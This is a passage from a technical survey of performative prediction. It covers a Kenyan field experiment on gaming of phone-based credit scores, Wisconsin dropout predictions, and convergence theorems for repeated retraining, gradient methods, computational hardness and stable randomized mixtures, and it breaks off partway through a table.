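Björkegren and colleagues tested a model of individual responses on real people. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they built a smartphone app that imitated digital credit, a kind of lending in which an algorithm scores applicants by how they use their phones. The app, which 1,557 people installed, recorded over 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants each week based on a prediction of a trait such as income.

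Their model is a version of the one with a linear score and quadratic cost. A person with natural behaviour x who faces a rule with weights θ moves to x + C⁻¹θ, where C is a cost matrix. The sign is positive because people now benefit from a high score. If C were the same for everyone, the population would form a location family, but the researchers let C vary between people.

To measure C, the costs of changing behaviour, the researchers offered randomly assigned payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The most recent full account, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), puts the cost parameter at 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. At those costs, a payment of one cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only about 2 more calls.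 Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then compared two ways of choosing the rule. The standard rule was fitted to data from weeks without incentives. The strategy-robust rule minimized the expected error after people had responded to it. The 2020 paper calls such robust rules "stable", but in performative prediction's terms they aim at optimality, because the learner accounts for how each candidate rule changes the data. When the target was income, the standard rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. The robust rule reduced the payment slightly, to 0.542 cents, and the deduction much more, to 0.107 cents.

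For each rule, some participants saw the weights and others did not. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the weekly payment, pooled over all the predicted traits. The average payment was between $3.50 and $4.

| Rule | Weights hidden | Weights revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, when revealed, had an error 9.3% above that of the hidden standard rule, so anticipating the response removed more than half of the increase. The result for income alone is much less certain, at $3.68 against $3.48 with standard errors of about $0.20. The traits were also hard to predict, with phone use explaining under 3% of the variation in income.

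Jagadeesan and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for noisy response, and the averages are consistent with it. When the app paid participants to look like high earners, those who did not know the weights tended to move the wrong way, making about 5 fewer calls and sending 12 more texts. Those who knew the weights made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own, and some of the scatter is ordinary week-to-week variation in phone use. The payment rose smoothly with the score between a floor and a cap, so the experiment can't show whether people crowd at a threshold.

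Newer analysis supports parts of the simple model. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) find that behaviour changes roughly in proportion to the incentive, as a quadratic cost implies, although people seem to react less to penalties than to rewards. People differed most on the behaviours that were easiest to change on average, which counts against a pure location family. The model of responses also overestimated the standard rule's error once the weights were revealed, predicting $7.78 against the actual $4.64, but it was close for the robust rule, predicting $4.02 against $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding rules that invite gaming, and that it may not need precise costs.

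The researchers also tried a cheaper way to measure the costs of changing phone use, asking 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond. The experiment found calls about 14 times as costly to change as texts, while the survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.4. The researchers' model still predicted an error of $3.64 for an income rule built on the survey answers when revealed, compared with $3.59 for a rule built on the measured costs and $3.88 for a standard rule. Nobody deployed the survey-based rule to test this prediction.

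All of this evidence comes from fieldwork in 2019 and early 2020, in which the rewards were a few dollars and people had a week to respond to each rule. Borrowers who want a large loan and have months to learn how a lender scores them may respond more strongly and with less noise.

### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

In Kenya, changing phone use did not change anyone's income, so only the features responded to the model. A school that receives a dropout prediction can change whether the student drops out. In that case the school is responding rather than the student, so a cost function for changing features does not describe the response.

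Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which Perdomo Silva studied, ran from 2012 to 2023. In such a system, pupils just above and just below the cutoff for being labelled at risk are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be the effect of the label. This comparison would measure the distribution map only near the cutoff and only for the deployed model, so it would not show the effect of a different model.

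It is hard to establish why Perdomo Silva found no sign of such an effect. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin gave schools no guidance on how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did in response. Schools may therefore have ignored the scores, or they may have given extra help that did not work. In terms of the distribution map, the model barely changed graduation rates in either case, but only the first suggests that the same scores could have a large effect if schools began to act on them.

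## When retraining converges to a stable model

An institution whose model no longer fits its data usually collects new data and trains again. Perdomo and colleagues study an exact version of this habit, repeated risk minimization, or retraining for short. The learner deploys a model, waits for the data it brings about, fits the best model to those data, deploys that one, and repeats. If G(θ) is the model with the lowest expected loss on D(θ), the rule is

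θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ).

A stable model satisfies G(θ) = θ, so retraining stops if it ever reaches one. Nothing in the definition guarantees that it will.

Retraining converges to a stable model on the biased coin with μ = ε = 0.2. The best fit to the coin flips under model θ is G(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ. The table shows retraining from even odds, θ = 0.

| Round | New model θ | Distance from 0.25 | Loss on the old data | Loss after the coins react |
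|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.1924 | 0.1886 |
| 3 | 0.248 | 0.002 | 0.1885 | 0.1877 |
| 4 | 0.2496 | 0.0004 | 0.1877 | 0.1875 |

The stable model is 0.25, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance. The change in loss after each release also shrinks, from 0.0160 in round 1 to 0.0002 in round 4. A learner can observe this decrease without knowing the stable model.

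### The convergence theorem

Suppose the loss is γ-strongly convex and β-jointly smooth, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two models θ and φ,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

If two learners deploy different models and each retrains once, the distance between their new models is at most ρ times the distance between the old ones. When ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After t rounds, the distance to the stable model is at most ρᵗ times the initial distance. This is called linear convergence because the bound is a straight line in t on a logarithmic scale.

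The proof compares the best fits to two data sets. Let f be the expected loss on D(θ), minimized at a = G(θ), and let h be the expected loss on D(φ), minimized at b = G(φ). The aim is to show that a and b are close.

1. Strong convexity gives two inequalities. Since a minimizes f, f(b) is at least f(a) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖². Since f lies above its tangent at b, f(a) is at least f(b) + ∇f(b)·(a − b) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖². Adding them gives ∇f(b)·(a − b) ≤ −γ‖a − b‖². In other words, f slopes downhill from b towards a, and the slope is steep if a is far away.
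2. Since b minimizes h, h can't slope downhill from b in any allowed direction, so ∇h(b)·(a − b) ≥ 0.
3. The slopes in steps 1 and 2 therefore differ by at least γ‖a − b‖², and only the data can account for the difference. For a single example z, the slope is ∇ℓ(z; b)·(a − b). Joint smoothness means that it changes by at most β‖a − b‖ per unit of change in z. Reshaping D(φ) into D(θ) takes at most ε‖θ − φ‖ of work, so the average slope changes by at most β‖a − b‖ × ε‖θ − φ‖.
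4. Hence γ‖a − b‖² ≤ εβ‖a − b‖‖θ − φ‖. Dividing by γ‖a − b‖ gives the theorem's inequality.

The rest follows from the Banach fixed-point theorem, a standard result. Each change in the deployed model is at most ρ times the previous change, so the changes add up to a finite total and the sequence converges to a limit, which must be stable. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would leave both unchanged, but it must bring any two different models closer together.

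A learner can use the same argument to decide when to stop retraining. If a round of retraining changes the model by s, the stable model is at most s/(1 − ρ) away from the model before that round. For the coin, the first round changes the model by 0.2, so the bound is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is exactly the distance from θ = 0 to the stable model. To use this rule, the learner needs an upper limit on ρ, and therefore on ε, which it generally does not know.

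By the theorem, log(initial distance/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds of retraining are enough to get within δ of the stable model. Reducing the distance from 0.25 to 0.001 takes at most 7 rounds when ρ = 0.2 and at most 56 when ρ = 0.9. Each round has to last long enough for the population to finish reacting, so 56 rounds of retraining a lending model could take decades.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

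Perdomo and colleagues construct an example for each assumption in which retraining never settles because that assumption fails.

The example without strong convexity uses a loss that is a straight line. Let the outcome be y = εθ whenever the learner deploys θ, let the loss of a model φ be βyφ, and restrict parameters to the range from −1 to 1. The decoupled risk is then

DPR(θ, φ) = εβθφ.

If the deployed θ is positive, this line slopes upwards in φ and its minimum is at φ = −1. Once the learner deploys −1, the line slopes downwards and its minimum is at φ = 1. A learner who starts at 0.01 therefore gets −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on forever, however small ε is. With ε = 0.001 and β = 1, the first line has a slope of only 0.00001, but its minimum is still at one end because it has no curvature.

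The only stable model here is θ = 0. The performative risk is εβθ², so this model is also optimal. Retraining, however, alternates between the two models with the highest performative risk in the range.

Adding a penalty (γ/2)φ² to the loss gives it curvature and changes the best fit to −(εβ/γ)θ. With ε = 0.001, β = 1 and γ = 0.01, each round of retraining multiplies θ by −0.1, so a sequence starting at θ = 1 continues −0.1, 0.01, −0.001 and converges to 0. However, retraining now finds a model that is stable for the penalized loss but generally not for the original one.

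The example also shows that retraining can fail to find a stable model even when one exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that some stable model exists for any finite sensitivity if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. The straight-line loss meets these conditions, but retraining reaches its stable model only if it starts at 0.

For the case without joint smoothness, the outcome is again y = εθ, and the loss is

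C·max(−1, yφ) + (γ/2)(φ − 1)².

The second term makes the loss strongly convex and pulls φ towards 1. The first has a kink where yφ = −1, so its gradient jumps and no finite β exists. Take ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 30. If the learner deploys θ = 2, the outcome is 0.2. The first term is then lowest when φ is −5 or less, and C is large enough that the learner moves to −5. Deploying −5 makes the outcome −0.5, and the first term is then lowest when φ is 2 or more, so the learner returns to 2 and keeps alternating between the two values. For any other positive ε and γ, a large enough C also makes the learner alternate between two models.

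Retraining can diverge when ρ is 1 or more, even if both conditions on the loss hold. With squared error and an outcome of 1 + εθ, the best fit is also 1 + εθ, and ρ = ε. If ε = 2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on without limit.

These examples show that a guarantee that covers every problem needs all of the assumptions. Retraining can still converge when an assumption fails, and it often does on particular problems where ρ is above 1.

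### Taking one gradient step per round

Fitting the best model in every round can be expensive. Repeated gradient descent replaces the full fit with one step down the slope of the loss on the current data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over D(θₜ)),

where the step size η is a small positive number. If a step would leave the allowed range, the learner moves to the nearest allowed point. This gradient is only the learning part of the performative risk's gradient, so the procedure searches for a stable model and not an optimal one.

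The 2020 theorem for this procedure has a stricter condition than the one for retraining. It requires a step size of at most 2/(β + γ) and a sensitivity of

ε < γ/((β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)).

Even with tiny steps, repeated gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only when ε < γ/(β + γ), compared with ε < γ/β for retraining. Perdomo and colleagues left open whether the difference was real or came from their method of proof.

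The coin suggests that it came from the proof. There β = γ = 2, and a step of size 0.5 turns θ into 0.2 + 0.2θ, which is exactly what retraining does. But the gradient theorem with η = 0.5 demands ε < 0.2, while the retraining theorem allows any ε below 1. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, settled the question. They prove that repeated gradient descent converges for every ε below γ/β if the step size is

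η = (γ − εβ)/(2(1 + ε²)β²)

and the stable model does not lie on the edge of the allowed range. For the coin this step size is about 0.19. Each step then removes 31% of the remaining distance, although the theorem promises only 15%. After four steps from θ = 0, the learner is at 0.193, while four rounds of retraining reach 0.2496.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that a guarantee can't go beyond γ/β, whatever the step sizes. Their example has an outcome z = 1 + εθ and a loss −βzφ + (γ/2)φ². At the deployed model, the slope of the loss is

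(γ − εβ)θ − β.

If εβ ≥ γ, the slope is negative at every θ ≥ 0, so a learner who starts at 0 keeps increasing θ and never converges. The same happens for any positive ε if γ = 0.

In this example, the data move in the same direction as the model. If they move in the opposite direction, small gradient steps can converge even when retraining diverges. Suppose the outcome is 1 − 2θ and the loss is squared error, which makes ρ equal to 2. Retraining from 0 gives 1, −1, 3, −5, overshooting the stable value of ⅓ by more each time. Each gradient step of size 0.1 instead multiplies the distance to ⅓ by 0.4. The theorems don't distinguish between these cases because ε limits how far the data move, but not in which direction.

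### Learning from samples

So far we have assumed that the learner knows D(θₜ) exactly. With a finite sample, the best fit differs from G(θₜ) in every round. To control this error, Perdomo and colleagues require samples large enough that their empirical distribution is within εδ of D(θₜ) in earth mover's distance, where δ is the accuracy the learner wants.

When the current model is more than δ away from the stable one, the sampling error is smaller than the ε-sensitivity bound on the distance between the current data distribution and the stable model's. The sampled data is therefore at most twice that bound away from the stable model's distribution, so a round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable one by at most 2ρ. This is why the condition tightens from ρ < 1 to ρ < ½. Once the model is within δ of the stable one, sampling noise may still move it, but with high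 probability it stays within δ.

The sample size this requires grows like 1/(εδ)ᵐ, where m is the number of features plus one for the outcome. For credit data with ten features, m = 11. If εδ = 0.1, the formula gives about 100 billion applicants per round, ignoring constants and a slowly growing logarithmic factor, which is more than any bank has. The number is this large because the theorem requires the sample to resemble the entire distribution, although fitting a model only requires a good estimate of the average gradient.

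### How often to release a new model

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the problem by working with the gradient directly. They analyse the stochastic gradient method, which updates the parameters after each example by taking a small step down the slope of the loss on that example. The learner has to decide when to release the updated parameters, since only a release changes the data.

- Under greedy deployment, the learner releases the model after every step. Each example comes from the data of a slightly different model.
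- Under lazy deployment, the learner takes many steps on examples from one model's data, then releases the result. The number of steps grows from one release to the next, in proportion to kᵅ for the k-th release, where α is a positive number the learner chooses.

Both methods converge to the stable model whenever ρ is below 1, provided that the gradients are not too noisy. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model after k steps is at most a constant divided by

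(γ − εβ)²k + 8L²,

where L limits how fast the size of the gradients grows away from the best fit. This is the usual 1/k rate of the stochastic gradient method on fixed data, with γ − εβ in place of the curvature γ. Performative effects thus act like a loss of curvature. With β = γ = 1, sensitivity of 0.2 leaves 0.8 of the curvature, and sensitivity of 0.9 leaves 0.1. For large k, the bound at 0.9 is 64 times as high.

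Under lazy deployment, the data stay fixed between releases, so the learner approaches G(θₖ) as it would in ordinary supervised learning, and the sequence of releases approximates repeated retraining. The part of the error that comes from a bad starting point is multiplied by about ρ at each release, and the remaining squared error falls roughly like 1/kᵅ. Under greedy deployment, the part from the starting point shrinks much more slowly, in line with the 1/k rate for the squared distance.

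The table gives the order of magnitude of what each method needs to get within δ = 0.01 of the stable model, without constants.

| Method | Examples | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 100,000 | 10 |

A larger α reduces both numbers, but neither includes the starting error. If ρ = 0.9, 35% of the initial distance to the stable model can remain after ten releases, however many examples the learner collects between them.

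Beyond computing, each release requires technical work to put the new model into production and burdens the people who must adapt to it, as Mendler-Dünner and colleagues mention. Greedy deployment also seems hard to use outside a simulation, because it assumes that the population has fully reacted to each model before the next example arrives. Its step size depends on the sensitivity ε, so a learner who underestimates ε may choose steps that are too large or too small for the guarantee. The step size for lazy deployment does not depend on ε, although the number of steps before the first release does. An institution that can simulate the reaction accurately avoids the burdens of repeated releases because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it can run as many rounds as it likes inside the simulation.

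Simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues support the comparison. In one, the learner estimates the mean of a normal distribution, and announcing an estimate θ shifts the mean to 10 + εθ. The stable estimate is 10/(1 − ε), which is 12.5 for ε = 0.2 and 100 for ε = 0.9. Greedy deployment converged faster when ε was small, and lazy deployment did better when ε was large. Among lazy schedules, a small α made faster progress early on, but a large α did better in the long run.

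### Why ordinary methods still work

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, explain why a method designed for fixed data can keep its speed when every release changes the data. They compare the real learner with an imaginary one that draws examples from D(θ_PS), the data that the stable model produces, and looks for the best fit to them. This is an ordinary problem with fixed data, and its solution is the stable model. The real learner can't solve it directly, because it can't sample from D(θ_PS) without already having the stable model.

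What the real learner does have is data from its current model θ. The average gradient on these data differs from the average gradient on D(θ_PS) by at most β times the earth mover's distance between the two distributions, and therefore by at most

εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖.

The real learner's gradients differ from the imaginary learner's by an error that shrinks to zero as the real learner approaches the stable model. For the coin at θ = 0, the gradient is −0.4 on the current data and −0.5 on the stable model's data. The error of 0.1 equals εβ times the distance to the stable model (0.2 × 2 × 0.25). At θ = 0.24, the error is 0.004.

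Curvature pulls the imaginary learner towards the stable model with a strength of at least γ‖θ − θ_PS‖. The error can weaken that pull by at most εβ‖θ − θ_PS‖. The remaining pull is at least (γ − εβ)‖θ − θ_PS‖, which is why the greedy bound uses the reduced curvature γ − εβ. An error of constant size would stop the learner some distance short of the stable model.

Drusvyatskiy and Xiao add a similar bound for the loss itself. A shift in the data can raise or lower the loss of all models by a large amount, for example if outcomes become harder to predict. But training depends only on differences in loss between models. The shift changes the difference between two models' losses by at most β times the distance between the models times the distance between the distributions. When both distances are small, their product is much smaller than either.

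The argument concerns the data rather than any particular algorithm, so it applies to many standard methods, including accelerated ones. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao prove that these methods are essentially as efficient as they are on fixed data if the performative effects are weak enough. They also modify the methods so that the number of releases grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy, without requiring substantially more examples. Neither greedy nor lazy deployment achieves so few releases with so few examples in the bounds of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues.

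### Retraining a simulated credit score

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in their credit-scoring simulator, where borrowers respond to the model's weights by changing only 3 of their 10 features: the share of their credit lines they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. In the records, 45% of the people defaulted, and their reactions to the model do not change who defaults.

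In each round, the bank fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex. The bank sees the whole population, so there is no sampling error.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. Only one of the values tried, ε = 0.01, meets the theorem's condition, and even there the guarantee is pessimistic. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put β at 4.72 for these data, which makes ρ about 0.87. At that rate, cutting the distance to the stable model by a factor of 1,000 could take about 50 rounds.

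Repeated gradient descent behaved similarly but took more rounds, as expected, because each round takes only one gradient step. None of the tested values of ε met the 2020 condition for its convergence. The later theorem covers ε = 0.01, but with a step size thousands of times smaller than the experiment's. At the guaranteed rate, halving the distance to the stable model would take more than a million steps.

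Perdomo and colleagues also ran a version with two features, both changeable, so they could plot the model's path over the performative risk. Retraining ended close to the optimal model when ε was small, but the model jumped back and forth and never settled when ε was large.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used the ten-feature simulator to compare release schedules, drawing one borrower at a time. Greedy deployment did better with ε = 0.001, which satisfies the condition, but lazy deployment did much better with ε = 100, which is far too large to satisfy it. Longer gaps between releases also helped in the second experiment. There they had to tune the steps by hand, because the theory's step size for greedy deployment is meaningless when γ − εβ is negative.

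### Whether old data can speed up retraining

Ordinary retraining uses only the latest data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues ask how much a learner could gain by also using older data. They first prove that the rate ρᵗ for ordinary retraining can't be improved without further assumptions. The coin attains this rate, since its distance to the stable model is multiplied by exactly ρ = 0.2 each round.

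Khorsandi and colleagues then consider every method that fits each new model to a weighted mix of the data sets collected so far. Such a method has the same stable models as retraining, because once the deployed model stops changing, new data sets all come from the same distribution. In the setting of the 2020 theorem, they construct a problem on which no such method converges faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ.

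The problem has a long list of parameters, all starting at 0. The data from the first model contain information only about the first parameter. Once the learner deploys a model with a nonzero first parameter, the population's reaction provides information about the second, and so on. After t rounds, the learner has found nonzero values for at most t parameters, however it combines data from earlier rounds, while the stable model has nonzero values for all of them. The size of the part still missing is multiplied each round by ρ/(2 − ρ), which is never below ρ/2. With ρ = 0.8, this factor is about 0.67, so reducing the distance to the stable model a hundredfold would take at least about 12 rounds, compared with about 21 at the guaranteed rate of ordinary retraining.

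Khorsandi and colleagues also prove that a method that fits each model to an equal mix of the last two data sets converges when the strength of the performative effects is as high as 2/√3, or about 1.155. Ordinary retraining can fail at anything above 1. They prove this result in a different framework, which measures sensitivity by how the data change with the model's predictions rather than its parameters, and they don't prove it for ρ. They have also tried to prove a better result for averages of more than two data sets, without success so far.

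Averaging the last two data sets helps when retraining overshoots, but it can also slow convergence. On the coin, retraining gives 0.2, 0.22, 0.242, 0.2462 with averaging and 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 without it. Averaging is slower here because the model moves steadily in one direction and the older data lag behind it. If the outcome is instead 1 − 0.9θ, ordinary retraining with squared error jumps from one side of the stable model to the other and keeps 90% of the distance each time. Averaging cancels part of the jump and leaves about 67% of the distance per round in the long run.

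Another way to damp the jumps is to penalize each new model for moving away from the last one. Khorsandi and colleagues derive convergence rates for this version and find that the guaranteed rate is no better than for ordinary retraining. Their lower bound of (ρ/2)ᵗ also applies to this version.

In their main experiment, the learner again predicts loan defaults from public credit records, but the population reacts by a different rule. Rejected applicants draw new values for their changeable features, so values that lead to rejection become rarer. The experiment compares training on only the latest data set with training on mixes of the last two, the last four, the more recent half, and all of them. Using two data sets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each release, especially in the early rounds, and the advantage remained after 50 rounds. Adding more data sets helped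 less and less, while computing time and memory per round grew in proportion to their number.

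## Strong or abrupt effects, and stability by randomizing

Retraining is guaranteed to converge only when ρ < 1, where ρ is the strength of performative effects relative to the curvature of the loss. Above 1, a stable model can be extremely hard to find. If the data change abruptly as the model changes, a stable model may not exist. A learner can avoid both problems by randomizing among several models, but this gives a weaker kind of stability.

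### A response with no stable model

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the learner predicts an outcome with a single number between 0 and 1 and minimizes the squared error. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½, and 0 otherwise. If the learner deploys 0.3, the outcome is 1, so the best fit to the new data is 1. Deploying 1 makes the outcome 0, so the best fit is 0. Deploying 0 makes the outcome 1 again, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. No other prediction is stable either, because the best fit is always 0 or 1.

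An optimal model does exist. A prediction θ of at least ½ has a performative risk of θ², which is lowest, at 0.25, when θ = ½. A prediction below ½ has a risk of (1 − θ)², which is always above 0.25. The optimal prediction is therefore ½, even though it brings about the outcome 0. The epidemic forecast of Boeken and colleagues has the same structure, since it triggers the measures that make it false.

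The guarantee that some stable model exists for a convex loss requires a finite sensitivity ε, which this example doesn't have. Moving the prediction from 0.499 to 0.5 moves the outcome by 1, which is 1,000 times as far, and a smaller move across 0.5 gives a larger ratio. Responses can jump like this whenever an institution acts only on predictions past a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites the Wisconsin dropout scores as a real case, although the estimated rise in graduation rates there was small and could not be reliably distinguished from zero.

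### Why a stable model can be hard to find

Suppose the outcome falls steadily instead of jumping, from 1 at a prediction of 0.45 to 0 at a prediction of 0.55. The sensitivity is now 10, and so is ρ. The prediction ½ is stable, since it produces an outcome of exactly ½. Retraining doesn't converge to it, though. A learner who starts at 0.49 moves to 0.6, then 0, then 1, and keeps alternating between 0 and 1.

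With one parameter, the learner can find a stable model in another way. Some stable model always lies on the same side of the deployed prediction as the best fit to the resulting data, so the learner can deploy the midpoint of the remaining range and keep the half on that side. Ten deployments narrow the range from 1 to less than 0.001. With many parameters, the models no longer lie on a line, and the best fit to the current data can lie in a direction away from every stable model.

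*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides et al., January 2026) proves that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard when ρ is slightly above 1, so probably no replacement for retraining would remove this difficulty. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though finding it may take very long. The standard example is an enormous network of one-way links, in which each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node with no link in, the task is to find another node where a line of links begins or ends. Following the links from the given node must lead to such a node, because the line can't loop back and the network is finite, but the line may be exponentially long.

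A method is fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, is PPAD-hard. Nobody knows a fast method for it, and most researchers doubt that one exists, but this has not been proved.

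The argument turns other hard problems into performative prediction problems. Let the loss be ½‖φ − z‖², and let every example brought about by model θ equal g(θ). The best fit to these data is g(θ) itself, so a stable model is a fixed point of g, meaning a θ with g(θ) = θ. Here β = γ = 1, and ρ is the sensitivity of g. To get a hard problem with ρ close to 1, take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find and blend it with the current model:

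g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ).

The functions g and T have the same fixed points. If T changes by at most 5 per unit of change in θ and λ = 0.01, then ρ is at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04. A drawback of the blending is that g moves θ only a hundredth as far as T does, so the learner has to find the fixed point of g a hundred times as accurately to solve the problem for T.

The theorem's bound on ρ therefore depends on the accuracy δ. Here, a model is stable within δ if, judging by the slope of the loss at that model, no switch to another allowed model would lower the loss on the current model's data by more than δ. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding such a model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most about 1 + 68δ, which is about 1.07 for δ = 0.001.

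This holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model. Without limits on the parameters, finding a stable model would then only require solving a system of linear equations. But in the hard problems, each parameter must lie between 0 and 1. Some parameters of a stable model may be exactly 0 or 1, and the learner has to work out which ones. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove hardness for other sets of allowed parameters, such as a ball, but only for an extremely small δ.

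The hardness result holds even if the learner knows the distribution map exactly. A learner who has to discover the map by deploying models may also need a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This second result requires no assumption about PPAD, and it holds even if each deployment reveals the exact best fit to the data.

Both are worst-case results. They rule out a method that works quickly on every problem with ρ above 1, but a particular lending problem may still be easy. For strategic classification, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable model, and suspect that it may be easier. They prove hardness only for a variant in which the institution also sets the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties.

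### The narrow range just above 1

Plain retraining can fail when ρ = 1. If the outcome is −θ and the loss is squared error, retraining from 1 alternates between 1 and −1 and never reaches the stable model, 0. The learner can still find the stable model by elimination. When ρ ≤ 1, a round of retraining never increases the distance between two models, and it does not change a stable model. The retrained model G(θ) is therefore at least as close to the stable model as θ is, so the learner can discard every candidate that is closer to θ than to G(θ). In the example, deploying 1 gives −1, which rules out all positive numbers. Deploying −1 then rules out all negative numbers, leaving only 0.

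With many parameters, the ellipsoid algorithm, a standard optimization method, organizes these cuts so that the running time stays polynomial in the number of parameters d and in log(1/δ). Anagnostides and colleagues show that the algorithm still works when ρ is very slightly above 1. They also cite a 2025 method by Jelena Diakonikolas that allows a larger ρ but takes much longer when δ is small. The table omits constant factors, except in the last row.

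| Strength of effects | Finding a model that is stable within δ |
|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining, in about log(1/δ)/(1 − ρ) rounds |
| ρ up to 1 + δ⁴ | Ellipsoid algorithm, in time polynomial in d and log(1/δ) |
| ρ up to 1 + δ | Diakonikolas's method, in time polynomial in 1/δ |
| ρ up to 1 + 68δ | PPAD-hard |

For δ = 0.01, the ellipsoid algorithm tolerates an excess over 1 on the order of 10⁻⁸, while Diakonikolas's method tolerates one on the order of 10⁻². Hardness also begins at an excess proportional to δ, so better methods can improve on hers by little more than a constant factor.

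Regularization, which made retraining converge for the straight-line loss, can also do so here, but retraining may then converge to a useless model. In the example where the outcome falls from 1 to 0 between predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, add a penalty of 19θ² to the squared error. The best fit is then a twentieth of the outcome, and each round of retraining at least halves the distance between any two models. Retraining now converges to a prediction of 0.05, which brings about an outcome of 1 and a squared error of 0.9025. The stable model of the original problem, ½, had no error. A penalty on the distance from ½ would have kept that model, but choosing it requires knowing the stable model in advance. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

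### Randomizing among models

Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by looking for a stable mixture instead of a stable model. A mixture μ is a set of models with a probability for each. The learner draws a model θ from μ, uses it, and records the data that result. The mixture is stable within δ if no single model φ has an average loss on the pooled records that is lower by more than δ:

E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] + δ for every φ, where θ is drawn from μ.

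If the mixture contains only one model and δ = 0, this is the ordinary definition of stability.

In the threshold example, suppose the learner predicts 0.49 or 0.5 with equal probability. When it predicts 0.49, the outcome is 1 and the loss is 0.51² = 0.2601. When it predicts 0.5, the outcome is 0 and the loss is 0.25. The average loss is about 0.255. Half of the pooled outcomes are 1, so the best single prediction for them is ½, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture misses stability by about 0.005, and replacing 0.49 with 0.499 reduces this gap to about 0.0005. No mixture reduces it to zero, because a mixture can match the best possible loss of 0.25 only by always predicting ½, and then every outcome is 0, so predicting 0 would be better.

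The definition assumes that people respond to the model the learner draws as they would if it were the only one. Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with a school system that draws a model for each prediction, where students respond to the score they get rather than to the mixture behind it. The assumption may fail if people know that the models vary, or if one person's response affects another's, as on a road network. The learner would then have to keep each model in use for everyone until the population had adjusted.

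### From low regret to a stable mixture

To find such mixtures, Farina and Perdomo turn to online learning, the study of learners who choose a model θₜ in each round t before seeing that round's example zₜ. After T rounds, the learner's regret is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min_φ Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ),

which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if Regret_T grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. This must hold for every sequence of examples, including one that an adversary chooses with full knowledge of the learner's models.

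Now suppose the learner deploys θₜ in round t and receives one example from D(θₜ).

1. An adversary who can choose any example after seeing θₜ can also choose the one that the population would produce. The no-regret guarantee therefore covers performative data, and the learner's average loss on the recorded examples exceeds that of any fixed φ by at most Regret_T/T.
2. The learner fixes θₜ before the draw, so the expected loss of θₜ on the new example is DPR(θₜ, θₜ), and that of φ is DPR(θₜ, φ). The luck of individual draws cancels out in expectation.
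3. The average of DPR(θₜ, θₜ) − DPR(θₜ, φ) over the rounds is therefore at most Regret_T/T in expectation. Averaging over rounds is the same as averaging over an even mixture of θ₁ to θ_T, so this mixture is stable within δ = Regret_T/T.

The argument doesn't rely on comparing the data that different models induce, so it works without a limit on sensitivity. The distribution map can be discontinuous, and the model can affect features and outcomes in any way.

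Known regret bounds then give convergence rates. In the table, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient and B is the greatest distance between two allowed models.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on δ after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
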